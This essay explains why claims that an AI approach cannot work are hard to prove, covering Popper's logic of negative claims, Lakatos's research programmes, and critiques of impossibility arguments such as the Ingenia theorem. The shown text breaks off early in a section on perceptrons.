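# Why it is hard to prove that an AI research approach will not work, and how to tell good reasons for skepticism from weak ones

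## What it means to say that an approach will not work

Researchers in artificial intelligence (AI) disagree about which methods can succeed, and many of their arguments depend on negative claims. A negative claim is a claim that no system in an approach will do a stated task within stated resources. An approach is an open family of possible systems that share a central idea, including variants that nobody has built yet. People can seldom prove negative claims. Some of the difficulty is technical, but much of it comes from the logical form of the claim and would arise in any subject.

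In *Climbing towards NLU*, Bender and Koller (2020) gave the words "Three plus five equals" five times to GPT-2, an OpenAI program that continues whatever text it receives. Four of the continuations began with a number (seven, six, ten and five), and the other turned into a story with no answer in it. Bender and Koller concluded that the problem was beyond GPT-2 "and, we would argue, any pure LM", where LM stands for language model. Anyone could check the claim about GPT-2 by running the program, but the claim about "any pure LM" covers every program of that type, including those that did not exist yet.

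### Neural networks and language models

GPT-2 is a neural network, as are most leading AI systems today. A neural network is a large calculation that passes numbers through layers of simple units. Each connection between two units has a weight, an adjustable number that determines how strongly the first unit affects the second. A computer sets the weights during training. It runs the network on examples, measures its errors, and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the errors, repeating this an enormous number of times. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey by more than 100 experts, gives the example of an image network whose first layers may come to detect edges and whose deeper layers may combine those edges into faces or objects.

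A network's architecture is the design that stays fixed during training. It determines what computations the network performs and which numbers training can adjust. Most leading general-purpose systems use an architecture called the transformer, whose distinctive part is a mechanism called attention. For each piece of the input, attention computes which other pieces matter most, such as which earlier words affect the meaning of the current one.

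A language model predicts text by computing how probable each possible next piece of a passage is. To write, it picks a likely piece, adds it to the passage and repeats the process. Bender and Koller use the term for any system trained only to predict strings of text, which is what they mean by "pure". Commercial systems now go through further training, including reinforcement learning, which rewards good outputs such as the right answer to a maths problem. Many also produce a chain of thought, which is intermediate text that the model generates before its answer and can use as input. The Safety Report illustrates the difference with a riddle about a thing that is dark in the morning, lives high up until ground and stays dry until drowned. A system that answered at once said "sugar cube", while one that first wrote out candidates, including a pencil and a candle, correctly answered "coffee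 bean".

### Five claims in the same words

Turing Award winner Yann LeCun is the best-known current critic of language models as a route to human-level intelligence. He sees the approach as essentially a dead end, according to a report on his lecture at Brown University (Brown University, 2026). The phrase "dead end" is common in these debates and can express at least five claims, which require different evidence.

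| What the speaker may mean | What would show it true | What would show it false |
|---|---|---|
| No system in the approach can do the task | An impossibility proof | One system that does it |
| No system can do it at a feasible cost | A proof that the cost must exceed a stated budget | One system that does it within the budget |
| The present versions will fail | Tests of those versions | Tests of those versions |
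| A rival approach will get there first | The rival does the task first | This approach does the task first |
| The approach is not worth funding | A comparison of odds, benefits, costs and other uses of the money | The same comparison, if it favours the approach |

Only mathematics can establish the claim in the first row, and it has done so for some narrow classes of system, most famously the perceptron, an early neural network. In *Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism*, Guerzhoy (2026) sorts the arguments against language models by the supposed obstacle. Some critics argue that no computer could produce human-level language, or that none could do so in a reasonable time. Others argue that a network could do it but could never learn to from a feasible amount of data, or that a network cannot represent the necessary calculation. Still others hold that language is not a matter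 of computation. Guerzhoy finds that a surprisingly large number of the arguments, including some that sound like claims of impossibility, are really about learning from feasible data, which moves them from the first row of the table to the second. He also insists on distinguishing "cannot", which needs a proof, from "may be unable to", which expresses a conjecture.

A claim about feasible cost needs a figure, because budgets grow. The version of GPT-2 that failed to add three and five had 774 million weights. Its successor GPT-3, which OpenAI described in May 2020, had 175 billion, about 226 times as many. If a critic says "not at any realistic scale" without naming the scale, readers will have to decide for themselves, years later, whether the critic was right.

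Claims about what present versions of an approach cannot do are the easiest to check, but they also go out of date fastest. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which drew on evidence published before December 2025, lists tasks that most experts agreed general-purpose AI could not perform. One was solving maths and science problems that require "novel insight or heavy compositional reasoning". On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the company Anthropic, announced that he and the company's model Claude had found a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about the prime numbers that had stood since 1859. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) describes a proof of 17 million lines in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. Independent mathematicians confirmed the proof the next day with several checking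 programs. The experts' list may have been fair for the systems of 2025, but as a claim about the limits of the approach it was wrong within a year.

The last two rows are about competition and money, and LeCun holds several of the claims together. In the lecture he said that an industry with hundreds of billions invested was counting on language models to reach human-level intelligence, and he called that idea "complete BS". His own company, AMI Labs, had just raised over $1 billion to build world models, systems that predict what the world will be like after an action. A listener could take his remarks as a claim about what language models can do, a forecast about who will win, or advice to investors. If world models reached human-level intelligence in 2030 and language models in 2035, the forecast would be right, but the claim that language models can't get there would be false. Investing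 in an approach that is unlikely to work can also be reasonable if the attempt is cheap and the payoff is large enough.

In the podcast episode *EP20* (2025), LeCun says that superintelligence will not come from training on more synthetic data (examples that computers generate), hiring thousands of people to teach the system after its main training, or inventing new tweaks to reinforcement learning. He says this is "just never going to work". That claim is bolder than "dead end", and more useful because it specifies which modifications he rules out. It still doesn't include a budget or an agreed test for superintelligence.

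### One success against any number of failures

The first two claims in the table have a simple logical skeleton. Let $F$ be the family of systems, $T$ the task and $B$ the budget. To say that the approach works is to say

$$\exists s \in F : s \text{ does } T \text{ within } B,$$

which reads "there is at least one system $s$ in $F$ that does $T$ within $B$". The denial is

$$\forall s \in F : s \text{ does not do } T \text{ within } B,$$

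or "every system in $F$ fails". A single success proves the first statement and refutes the second. A hundred failures leave both standing, so long as the family has a hundred-and-first member.

The philosopher Karl Popper emphasised this asymmetry. He called a statement strictly existential if it says that something exists without limiting where or when. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper* gives "unicorns exist" as an example. One unicorn would verify it, but no search could refute it, because nobody can look everywhere. For the same reason, no search could verify "there are no unicorns", though one unicorn would refute it. Popper pointed out that laws of nature have this negative form too. For example, the conservation of energy implies that there is no perpetual motion machine. A claim that an AI approach will not work therefore has the same form as a law of nature,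 and one observation could refute it. Physicists can reject perpetual motion without inspecting every possible machine because they have a well-tested theory that explains why the machines fail, which a critic with only a list of failures lacks.

The supporter of an approach is logically worse off than a skeptic in one respect, because no experiment can refute the claim that some system in a family will work. The claim becomes testable only when somebody specifies where to look. Chemists searched in vain for element 72, now called hafnium, until Niels Bohr's theory of the atom predicted several of its properties, which gave them something specific to search for. A supporter makes a claim testable in the same way by saying which system will do the task, at what size and by what date.

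A counterexample to the claim about "any pure LM" appeared in May 2020, some weeks before the July conference at which Bender and Koller published their paper. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* introduced GPT-3, which had learned only by predicting text and so fell within their definition. With a few worked examples in its prompt, GPT-3 answered all of 2,000 two-digit additions correctly, and 80.2% of the three-digit ones. The next smaller model in the series, with 13 billion weights, got two-digit addition and subtraction right only about half the time. If OpenAI had stopped at that model, the claim would have seemed much stronger than it was.

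Even a single success needs checking before it can refute a claim that an approach will not work. GPT-3 might have memorised the sums, so OpenAI's researchers searched the training data for their 2,000 three-digit addition problems and found 17 of them, or 0.8%. They also noticed that wrong answers often came from a failure to carry a one, which suggests the model was calculating rather than reciting. It also matters which claim the success refutes. Accuracy fell to about 25% on four-digit sums and to 9 or 10% on five-digit sums, so GPT-3 would not have refuted a claim that no pure language model can add numbers of arbitrary length. Nor did it refute Bender and Koller's main thesis, that a system with access only to the form of language cannot learn its meaning. On their account, the right answer to a sum does not prove understanding, so Guerzhoy treats that thesis separately from their prediction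 about arithmetic.

### Why an open family is hard to test

Testing would settle the question if $F$ contained only three programs, but an approach has no complete list of members. When a critic shows that a model fails, its supporters can build a larger one, change the data, let it write a chain of thought or connect it to a calculator, and then ask the critic to start again. This can look like cheating, but most engineering is done this way.

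The philosopher Imre Lakatos, a colleague of Popper's, thought that established sciences behave in much the same way. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imre Lakatos*, he described a research programme as a hard core of central ideas inside a protective belt of auxiliary assumptions. When a prediction fails, scientists keep the core and alter the belt. Copernicus's theory that the Earth circles the Sun, published in 1543, implied that the nearer stars should shift slightly against the farther ones over the year, but nobody could detect any shift until 1838. The astronomers who had blamed their instruments were right. Other astronomers knew for decades that Mercury's orbit drifted in a way that Newton's theory could not explain, but they kept the theory and looked for another cause. This time the core was at fault, and Einstein's theory replaced it. Lakatos thought that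 both groups had behaved reasonably, and it is hard to name any evidence available at the time that would have shown either group whether the core or the belt was at fault.

Lakatos called a research programme progressive if its successive versions predict new and surprising facts and some of those predictions come true. He called it degenerating if its revisions only explain away failures. Newton's theory was progressive in this sense, because Edmond Halley used it to predict when and where a comet would return, and it did. "Make it bigger" was a good answer to GPT-2's trouble with arithmetic because it gave a testable prediction that a larger model would do better, and GPT-3 did. If GPT-3 and ten larger models after it had also failed, the same answer would eventually have become meaningless, since no result could have counted against it. Any verdict against the approach would still have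 been provisional, because Lakatos allowed that a degenerating programme can recover.

Critics can also abuse a loose definition of the approach they criticize. Today's reasoning systems learn partly through reinforcement learning, so by Bender and Koller's definition they are not pure language models, and nothing they do can refute a claim about pure ones. Excluding them is fair if the critic set the definition beforehand, but less fair if the critic counts systems as language models when they fail and excludes them when they succeed. LeCun at least can't exclude a system for using reinforcement learning, because his list includes it among the approaches he expects to fail.

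### How much a failure should count

Failures that prove nothing can still be evidence, and Bayes' rule says how much. It is easiest to use with odds. Odds of 3 to 1 in favour of a claim mean a probability of 75%. The rule is

$$\text{new odds} = \text{old odds} \times \frac{P(\text{evidence, if the claim is true})}{P(\text{evidence, if the claim is false})}.$$

The fraction is the likelihood ratio, which measures how much more probable the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false.

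Suppose someone gives even odds to the claim that no system in a family will do a certain task within a certain budget. A laboratory then builds an early version within that budget, and it fails. If the claim is true, failure was certain. If the claim is false, some system in the family will succeed, but an early attempt might still have had an 80% chance of failing. The likelihood ratio is therefore 1 / 0.8 = 1.25, which raises the probability of the claim from 50% to about 56%. Ten such failures would raise it to about 90% if they were independent, but they rarely are. For example, failures of ten models with the same flaw in their training data are closer to one failure than to ten. A single real success would reduce the odds to zero, because it could not happen if the claim were true.

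Now suppose the approach's supporters had good grounds for giving this particular version a 90% chance of success. If the claim is false, the version had only a 10% chance of failing. The likelihood ratio is therefore 10, and a single failed experiment raises the claim's probability from 50% to about 91%, slightly more than the ten vague failures did together. If everybody knew that the version was far too small, failure was equally certain whether or not the claim is true, so the ratio is 1 and the experiment should not change anyone's mind.

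## What an impossibility proof would have to show

An impossibility proof is a mathematical proof that no member of a precisely defined class can do a precisely defined task. It can settle a question that no number of failed experiments could. For example, an n-gram model is an old kind of language model that chooses each symbol by looking only at a fixed number of symbols before it. In his taxonomy of skeptical arguments, Guerzhoy points out that no such model can add arbitrary whole numbers. Suppose a model looks at the last nine characters and gets the prompts "1000000000+1000000000=" and "5000000000+1000000000=". The last nine characters of both are eight zeros and an equals sign, so the model has to treat the prompts alike. It can't reliably answer both, because one answer begins with 2 and the other with 6. A model that looks at more characters fails in the same way on longer numbers.

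The argument doesn't depend on training data or hardware, so it covers n-gram models that nobody has built. It relies on a formal class of systems (n-gram models), a formal task (adding any two whole numbers), a resource limit (the fixed view) and reasoning that applies to every member of the class. Critics sometimes call language models "stochastic parrots", a phrase from a 2021 paper by Bender and colleagues, and Guerzhoy reads the phrase as an analogy with n-gram models. The proof technically applies to transformers too, because their input also has a maximum length. But in leading systems that length is hundreds of thousands of words, so the proof only rules out sums longer than anyone would type.

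### Why real approaches are hard to pin down

To prove a theorem about an approach, researchers must first replace the approach with a formally defined class of systems. A narrow class makes proofs possible. For example, researchers have proved limits on transformers of fixed depth that answer without a chain of thought, but those proofs no longer apply once supporters add one. A theorem about a very wide class, such as all computer programs, would still apply after such a change. However, it would not be specific to neural networks, and it would also apply to the human brain if the brain is a kind of computer.

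The task is no easier to define. Guerzhoy's taxonomy is about "human-level language generation", a phrase he admits is hard to define formally. He suggests a demanding version of the Turing test, in which even expert judges can't tell the system's language from a person's, but he expects some skeptics to reject it. A proof would also need a mathematical description of passing, which a test administered by people doesn't provide.

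Complexity theory, a branch of computer science, studies how the resources a computation needs grow with the size $n$ of the problem. A method that takes $n^3$ steps runs in polynomial time, and one that takes $2^n$ steps runs in exponential time. At $n = 10$ they take 1,000 and 1,024 steps, but at $n = 100$ the first takes a million and the second about $10^{30}$. Computer scientists call a problem tractable if some method solves it in polynomial time, and they call the class of such yes-or-no problems P. The class NP contains the problems for which a computer can check a proposed solution in polynomial time, as with a completed Sudoku. A problem is NP-hard if a polynomial-time method for it would yield one for every problem in NP. Most computer scientists believe that P ≠ NP, which would mean that no NP-hard problem is tractable, but nobody has proved it. An intractability theorem therefore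 usually depends on an unproved assumption, and it describes a rate of growth, not how many dollars or years a particular project would need.

Finally, the proof has to cover methods that nobody has thought of yet. The usual technique is a reduction, a proof that any fast method for the task could be used to build a fast method for another problem already known to be hard.

### The Ingenia theorem

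In *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* (2024), van Rooij, Guest and colleagues make the most ambitious recent attempt to supply all four parts. They want to refute the idea that machine learning will inevitably produce artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with the generality of a human mind. They imagine an engineer, Dr. Ingenia, who has error-free data on what people do in different situations, with as many samples as she can process, and who can use any learning method, including future ones.

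They call her problem AI-by-Learning. A situation $s$ is a string of $n$ zeros and ones, and a behaviour is another such string. $B$ is the set of all possible behaviours, and $B_s$ is the set of behaviours that a human might show in situation $s$. A distribution $\mathcal{D}$ generates pairs of situations and behaviours. Dr. Ingenia draws samples from $\mathcal{D}$ and must find a program $A$, no longer than some limit $K$, for which

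$$P(\text{human-like}) \ge g + \epsilon(n), \quad \text{where } g = |B_s| / |B|.$$

The left side is the probability that the program's answer to a random situation $s$ belongs to $B_s$. On the right, $g$ is the success rate of blind guessing, and $\epsilon(n)$ is the required improvement. The bar is very low. If people might do any of 10 things out of 1,000, guessing succeeds 1% of the time, and the program has to do only slightly better. Dr. Ingenia also has to succeed only with some probability $\delta(n)$. Both $\epsilon(n)$ and $\delta(n)$ can be small as long as they are not negligible, which means that for large $n$ they stay above $1/n^d$ for some fixed $d$.

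The hard problem in the reduction is Perfect-vs-Chance. It supplies samples of $n$-bit strings, each with a label of 0 or 1, and a size $k$. It also comes with a promise that one of two things is true. Either some efficient program of size at most $k$ predicts every label correctly, or no program of that size is right with probability above

$$\frac{1}{2} + \frac{1}{2^{n^{1-c}}},$$

where $c$ is a constant between 0 and 1. The second term shrinks extremely fast. With $c = 1/2$ and $n = 10{,}000$ it is about $10^{-30}$, so in the second case short programs are practically useless. The task is to say which case holds. It sounds easy, because the cases are so far apart, but van Rooij and colleagues cite a 2022 theorem by Shuichi Hirahara that makes it intractable.

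Their proof then runs as follows.

1. Assume that some fast method $M$ solves AI-by-Learning, and take any instance of Perfect-vs-Chance.
2. Give $M$ the strings as if they were situations and the labels as if they were behaviours, with $K = k$. There are two possible behaviours and one is right, so guessing succeeds half the time.
3. Let $M$ produce a program, and test the program on fresh samples.
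4. Repeat this many times, because $M$ may succeed only occasionally, and keep the program with the best score. If $M$ succeeds in 1% of runs, 500 runs give a better than 99% chance of at least one success.
5. If the best program clearly beats one half, answer that a perfect program exists. Otherwise answer that none does.

If a perfect program exists, $M$ will eventually find one that beats guessing by a detectable margin. If no short program can beat guessing, $M$ can't find one, and the test will show this. So the procedure's answer is almost always right. Every step takes polynomial time, so the procedure would quickly solve a problem that has no fast solution. Van Rooij and colleagues conclude that $M$ cannot exist, and call this result the Ingenia theorem.

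They concluded from it that any AI system built in the next few decades is astronomically unlikely to resemble a human mind, or even a single coherent part of one, such as the capacity for language. They called present systems "decoys" and said these systems must be wrong in exponentially many situations.

### Human behaviour and arbitrary data

Guerzhoy's reply, *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible* (2024), identifies the flaw at the step where $M$ receives the strings and labels. Dr. Ingenia wanted a method that learns human behaviour, but the strings in Perfect-vs-Chance need not have anything to do with people. Her method could therefore succeed on human behaviour and fail on the strings, and the procedure would then give wrong answers. The gap is easy to miss because the proof uses $\mathcal{D}$ for two things. In the description of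 the problem, it stands for the distribution of human situations and behaviours, but in the reduction it stands for any distribution from which a computer can efficiently draw samples. *Computational Brain & Behavior*, which had published the theorem, published a version of Guerzhoy's reply in 2026.

The mathematics still holds if $M$ has to work on every such distribution, and Guerzhoy notes that the full proof in the appendix does require this. But then the theorem is about a different task. It shows that no fast method can learn everything a short program could predict. Computer scientists have known results of this type since Leslie Valiant founded the theory of learnability in 1984, and have not seen them as a reason to expect machine learning to fail.

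Guerzhoy also shows that the argument would rule out tasks that computers can learn. It doesn't depend on the situations being human ones, so one could replace the situations with photographs and the behaviours with labels such as "cat". The proof would then show that no computer can feasibly learn to classify the pictures in ImageNet, a large labelled collection, but a neural network learned to do so in 2012. For readers who doubt that the network really succeeded, Guerzhoy gives a simpler example. The proof would also rule out learning to tell whether an image's average brightness is above or below 128 on a scale from 0 to 255, which a computer can certainly do.

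Van Rooij and colleagues' theorem is not a lower bound on the difficulty of anything real engineers attempt, because it requires Dr. Ingenia's method to cope with arbitrary data. They described it as a reliable lower bound on the real problem because real engineers have worse data than she does and must do better than slightly beat chance. Those idealisations do make her task easier, but having to cope with arbitrary data makes it harder, possibly by far more.

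### Hard problems with easy instances

Guerzhoy compares the mistake to calling an easy instance of SAT intractable because SAT in general is NP-hard. An instance of SAT (short for satisfiability) is a list of conditions such as "A or B or not C", and the task is to find out whether some choice of true and false for the letters meets all of them. The problem is easy if every condition mentions at most two letters. A condition such as "A or B" means that if A is false, B must be true, so a computer can follow the chain of consequences from each choice. The conditions conflict only if making some letter true would force it to be false, and making it false would force it to be true.

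NP-hardness describes the worst case of a problem, which may be far harder than the instances met in practice. Human behaviour could be a hard case or an easy one, but it certainly has a great deal of structure. A record of human chess moves, for example, follows the rules of chess, and natural images have regularities that random dots lack. Guerzhoy argues that van Rooij and colleagues would have to show that human behaviour is unlearnable, and that they haven't done so. He doesn't claim that its structure makes it learnable.

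Complexity theory could still reveal practical limits on AI, although the forum post *10 quick takes about AGI* says it has no such implications because its results mostly concern fully general solutions and how the computing resources they need grow in the limit. That is a fair description of the Ingenia theorem. But cryptographers design ciphers to be hard to break on typical instances as well as the worst ones, and it would be a major surprise if a network learned to predict a sound cipher's output from samples. A critic who could show that some necessary part of human behaviour resembles a cipher would have a serious argument. More often, worst-case hardness and practical success coexist. *Respect the P v NP Problem* (2026), on the blog Computational Complexity, argues that AI and other advances have already brought most of the benefits people hoped for from P = NP, although no one has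 proved that P = NP.

### What a repair would need

Van Rooij and colleagues could base a defence on their claims that human cognition is general and that a person with pen and paper can in principle carry out any computation. If those claims are true, the data on human behaviour would contain the results of arbitrary algorithms, including ones that no machine could learn from examples. Van Rooij and colleagues also restrict $\mathcal{D}$ to distributions that a computer can sample efficiently, which excludes some impossible cases. Guerzhoy answers that the restriction still admits a vast number of distributions that look nothing like human behaviour, such as those that produce strings of symbols no person would write.

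He takes the point about arbitrary algorithms more seriously, but sees difficulties in it. People have little working memory, so they write down intermediate steps when they follow a long procedure. Learning may be much easier if the training data include those steps, and without them the problem may be impossible for an uninteresting reason. For example, nobody could learn to predict messages that a person encrypts with a secret random key, but no one would call that a failure to be human-like. It is also unclear whether people execute arbitrary algorithms. They may only use known procedures and close relatives of them, and the training data may contain working programs for many of these. A defender of the theorem would therefore have to find human behaviour that is both unlearnable and worth learning.

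Any repair also needs a mathematical definition of the distribution of human behaviour. A reduction has to show that a hard problem can be recast as a problem about that distribution, and nobody can show this if the distribution is defined only as "what people do". Guerzhoy thinks such a proof is conceivable, though it can't exist if human behaviour is learnable.

Van Rooij and colleagues don't need the theorem to challenge the claim that AGI is inevitable. They argue that anyone who makes this claim should have a procedure that is sure to find AGI in a realistic time, and Guerzhoy agrees that nobody has proved AGI to be inevitable. Their use of evidence is less convincing. They cite studies in which AI systems looked human-like until researchers tested them rigorously, and they treat this pattern as what the theorem predicts. They add that anyone who finds an AI system very human-like is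 not testing it critically enough. This rule lets them count failed tests as support for the theorem and dismiss any passed test as not critical enough.

### No Free Lunch

A repaired proof would also have to deal with inductive bias, a learning system's built-in tendency to prefer some patterns over others that fit the data equally well. Critics of machine learning sometimes cite the No Free Lunch theorems on this point, but the theorems are easy to misread. A small example shows the basic idea. Suppose an unknown rule labels each of the eight three-bit strings 0 or 1, and a learner sees the labels of six strings and must predict the other two. Four rules fit the labels it has seen, because the two missing labels could be 00, 01, 10 or 11. Whatever the learner predicts, both predictions are right under one of these rules, one is right under two of them, and neither is right under the fourth.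 Averaged over the four rules, the learner gets half of the new labels right, and so does every other learner, including one that guesses at random.

The theorems extend this to larger problems. If every possible rule is equally likely, no learning method is better than any other on data it hasn't seen. A learner can therefore succeed only if its inductive bias suits the problem. But this doesn't imply that learning will fail on any particular problem, because in the real world some rules are more likely than others. For example, convolutional networks, the type that first did well on ImageNet, apply the same small pattern detectors at every position in a picture. This gives them a bias towards patterns that mean the same thing wherever they appear, which helps with photographs but wouldn't help if the labels were random.

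The theorems also apply to brains, yet people learn a great deal. Whether learning from examples works depends on what the universe is like, as Guerzhoy notes with a reference to David Hume, so an argument that it will fail needs evidence about the universe. He concedes that nobody knows which inductive biases would suit AGI and that people may never find them, but he objects to treating that possibility as mathematically proven.

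### Five kinds of obstacle

Unlike most skeptical arguments, the Ingenia theorem is at least precise enough for someone to locate the flaw. The table below lists the five obstacles in Guerzhoy's taxonomy and adds the burden of proof each implies.

| Obstacle | The claim about human-level language | What a proof would have to establish |
|---|---|---|
| Computability | No computer could produce it, however long it ran | No program of any kind performs the task |
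| Complexity | A computer could produce it, but not in a feasible time | The cost grows too fast on the language that people use, not only in the worst case |
| Learnability | A suitable program exists, but a language model can't learn it from feasible data | Training fails on this kind of data, given the model's inductive bias |
| Representational capacity | No setting of a language model's weights would produce it | Every setting fails on some required input |
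| Category error | Producing it is not a computation at all | Mathematics can't settle it, because the dispute is about what language is |

Claims about computability often start from Kurt Gödel's incompleteness theorems of 1931, which show that any consistent formal system rich enough for arithmetic cannot prove some true statements. The physicist Roger Penrose used them to argue that human mathematical insight goes beyond what any ordinary computer can do. The essay *Paradigms for computation* describes how many intelligent people also used the theorems to conclude that computers would never do one thing or another. Their arguments needed a proof that humans escape the limits Gödel found, and they did not have one.

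The philosopher Jerry Fodor argued that a thinking system must work out which of its beliefs a new event affects, and that this task, known as the frame problem, is intractable in its general form. But he did not claim that people always solve the general form exactly. If they use shortcuts, a machine might too, so Guerzhoy classes Fodor's argument as one that human-level language *may* be intractable.

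Representational capacity is what an architecture could compute if its adjustable numbers were set ideally, while learnability is whether training can find those settings with a feasible amount of data and computation. Critics often confuse the two. LeCun argued in 2022 that human-level intelligence needs a world model, and the computer scientist Judea Pearl argued in 2018 that it needs reasoning about interventions, meaning what would happen if someone changed something. Universal approximation theorems show that large enough networks can represent a very wide range of functions, so the dispute must be about whether training on text would ever produce such mechanisms, even though both arguments can sound like claims that a neural network has no room for them. This is why so many of the arguments in Guerzhoy's collection concern learnability.

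Some criticisms can't be classified without asking the critic what they meant. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus holds that human-level language requires symbolic reasoning and that language models lack it. Guerzhoy reads this either as a claim about what present architectures can represent or as a claim that symbolic reasoning is intractable for neural networks of any size. A new architecture could answer the first claim but would be irrelevant to the second. In a 2023 newspaper essay, the linguist Noam Chomsky and two co-authors wrote that programs like ChatGPT can't balance creativity with moral constraint. This could mean that the programs will never produce text that looks like moral reasoning, which tests can refute, or that such text would not be real moral thinking, which no test of the output can refute.

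Guerzhoy reports that even the arguments he could state formally are far from proven, usually because cognitive science is not advanced enough to define the task or because the known theorems cover only the worst case. Supporters have similar trouble proving that an approach works. He expects that if someone ever builds a system with human-level language, people will see it working long before anyone proves that it is human-level.

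### The assumption that P differs from NP

Arguments about complexity and learnability usually assume that P ≠ NP, or the slightly stronger statement that even fast methods that use random choices can't solve every problem in NP. Guerzhoy thinks a skeptic who believes that minds are physical may be begging the question by assuming this. The Earth is a physical system, and it produced creatures that use language. If producing such creatures is intractable unless P = NP, then either P = NP or something exponentially unlikely happened on Earth. Believing in such an unlikely event seems worse to him than holding the unpopular view that P = NP.

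The argument is clever but leaves out a third possibility, which his own reply to van Rooij and colleagues suggests. Evolution may have solved an easy instance of a problem that is hard in general. Its success would then require neither a miracle nor P = NP. This wouldn't help the skeptic much, because engineers might find an easy instance too. The argument is also weaker against van Rooij and colleagues than against someone who thinks that no physical process could feasibly produce a mind. Van Rooij and colleagues accept that cognition may be a computation, and even a fast one. Their claim is about finding the program from samples of behaviour, which is not how evolution found it.

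Assumptions of this kind can also fail. The Exponential Time Hypothesis holds that a standard version of SAT requires exponential time, and researchers have derived many other limits from it. In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic refuted it, and every limit that rested only on the hypothesis lost its support. In *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026) lowered his confidence in P ≠ NP from 97% to 95%, then raised it to 96% when the two companies proved a related conjecture. The P versus NP question was still open in late November. *Rumors swirl that AI models have already cracked math secrets* (Basu and Sabin, 2026) explains that even a proof that P = NP might change little in practice, because the proof need not provide an algorithm fast enough to use. An algorithm that takes $n^{100}$ steps runs in polynomial time, but it needs $10^{100}$ steps when $n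 = 10$.

### A valid theorem with strict definitions

A correct proof can still establish less than its summary suggests. *Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-Level Reasoning* (Panigrahy and Sharan, 2025) proves that no AI system can be accurate, trusted and human-level at once. The result covers every system that a computer can run and does not assume P ≠ NP, but its meaning depends on how the paper defines the three terms. A system is accurate if it never gives a wrong answer, though it may reply "don't know". It is trusted if people assume it is accurate. It is human-level if it has some chance of solving each instance for which a human has a provably correct solution.

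The proof concerns a system $A$ that examines computer programs and judges whether they always stop. Panigrahy and Sharan build a program, named after Gödel, that takes as input a program $P$ and a supposed record of $A$ at work. The Gödel program checks whether the record is a genuine run in which $A$ concludes that $P$ always stops. If it isn't, the Gödel program stops at once. Otherwise, it runs $P$ on the same input and outputs something different from $P$'s output.

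If $A$ is accurate, the Gödel program always stops, because it runs $P$ only after $A$ has correctly concluded that $P$ stops. But $A$ can never conclude that the Gödel program itself stops. If it did, someone could feed the Gödel program a copy of itself and a record of $A$ reaching that conclusion. The program would then have to output something different from its own output, which is impossible. So anyone who trusts $A$ can prove in a few lines that the Gödel program always stops, while $A$ must reply "don't know" or never answer. By the definition, $A$ is not human-level.

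The result depends mostly on the definition of "human-level", since a single miss disqualifies a system that surpasses people at everything else. It otherwise depends on the definition of trust. The human's short proof begins from the premise that $A$ is accurate, and $A$ can't act on the same premise about itself without making a false or contradictory claim. A second AI system that trusted $A$ could solve the puzzle as easily as a person. Panigrahy and Sharan correctly answer that the second system would have a Gödel program of its own, but a person would face the same difficulty if someone could write out their reasoning as a program. Panigrahy and Sharan do not claim that humans are better than all AI systems, and they acknowledge that an accurate, trusted system could still solve a vast number of interesting problems.

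The result doesn't depend on perfect accuracy. In one version, $A$ only has to give probabilities within 0.25 of the truth, and there is still a program that stops with a probability of at least 99% on which $A$ always abstains. In another version, with a time limit of, say, a trillion steps, there is a program that provably runs past the limit. A person can prove this in a few lines, but $A$ needs almost a trillion steps to find it out. These are real limits on AI, but a headline that AI can't be both trustworthy and as capable as people would be misleading, because hardly anyone who hopes for human-level AI has these self-referential puzzles in mind.

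### An approach that mathematicians could define

In one field, computational complexity, researchers have proved that a whole approach to proving impossibility will fail, including versions that nobody had tried. One way to prove P ≠ NP would be to show that some problem in NP requires circuits (networks of simple logic gates) whose size grows faster than any polynomial. Mathematicians had proved weaker results of this type by finding a property that functions with small circuits never have, then showing that the function they cared about has it. In 1994 Alexander Razborov and Steven Rudich called such a proof natural if a reasonable share of all functions have the property and a computer can check for it efficiently from a complete table of a function's values. The proofs of the main circuit results at the time met both conditions.

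Razborov and Rudich then connected natural proofs to cryptography. A small circuit can compute a pseudorandom function, but no efficient test can tell the function from a truly random one. Suppose there were a natural proof that a problem in NP requires large circuits. Pseudorandom functions have small circuits, so none of them would have the property used in the proof, while truly random functions would have it reasonably often. Checking for the property would therefore be an efficient way to tell the two apart, which contradicts the definition of a pseudorandom function. So if strong enough pseudorandom functions exist, as most cryptographers believe, no natural proof can show that P ≠ NP.

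Razborov and Rudich's result is a negative claim about an approach, and it has every part that the Ingenia theorem lacked. They could define the family of proofs exactly because proofs are already mathematical objects, and the task was also a formal statement. Their conclusion depends on an assumption, but they stated it openly and others can challenge it. Nobody can yet define "deep learning" or "language models" that exactly without leaving out most of what researchers might try.

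Even so, the theorem ruled out only one family of proofs and left open whether another kind could succeed. On 23 November 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI each published a proof of Valiant's conjecture that VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic relative of P ≠ NP that researchers had treated as a warm-up for it since the late 1970s. According to Aaronson, both proofs end with diagonalization, and this should be what lets them avoid the natural-proofs barrier. Diagonalization is an older technique that Gödel and Alan Turing used, and the theorem of Panigrahy and Sharan also relies on it. Neither proof uses Geometric Complexity Theory, a research programme aimed directly at a question they answer. Nobody had shown that the programme could not succeed, but a different approach answered the question first.

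## Limits proved for perceptrons and transformers

Particular network designs are easier to define than whole approaches, and mathematicians have proved limits on two kinds that engineers have built, the perceptron and the transformer. The American researcher Frank Rosenblatt developed the perceptron in the late 1950s with money from the US Office of Naval Research. The theorems are correct in both cases, but we still need to check how far they support the conclusions people drew from them.

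### A unit that weighs evidence

A perceptron decides whether a picture fits a pattern by adding up evidence. Rosenblatt's first machine had a grid of 20 by 20 inputs, 512 intermediate units and 8 output units, according to Olazaran's doctoral thesis, *Historical Sociology of Neural Network Research* (1991). Each intermediate unit took signals from at most 40 points of the picture, through fixed connections. An output unit multiplied each signal it received by a weight, added the results and fired if the total exceeded a threshold. Training adjusted only the weights of the output units. Rosenblatt proved that if any setting of these weights did a task, his training rule would find one after a finite number of corrections. The proof left open which tasks had such a setting.

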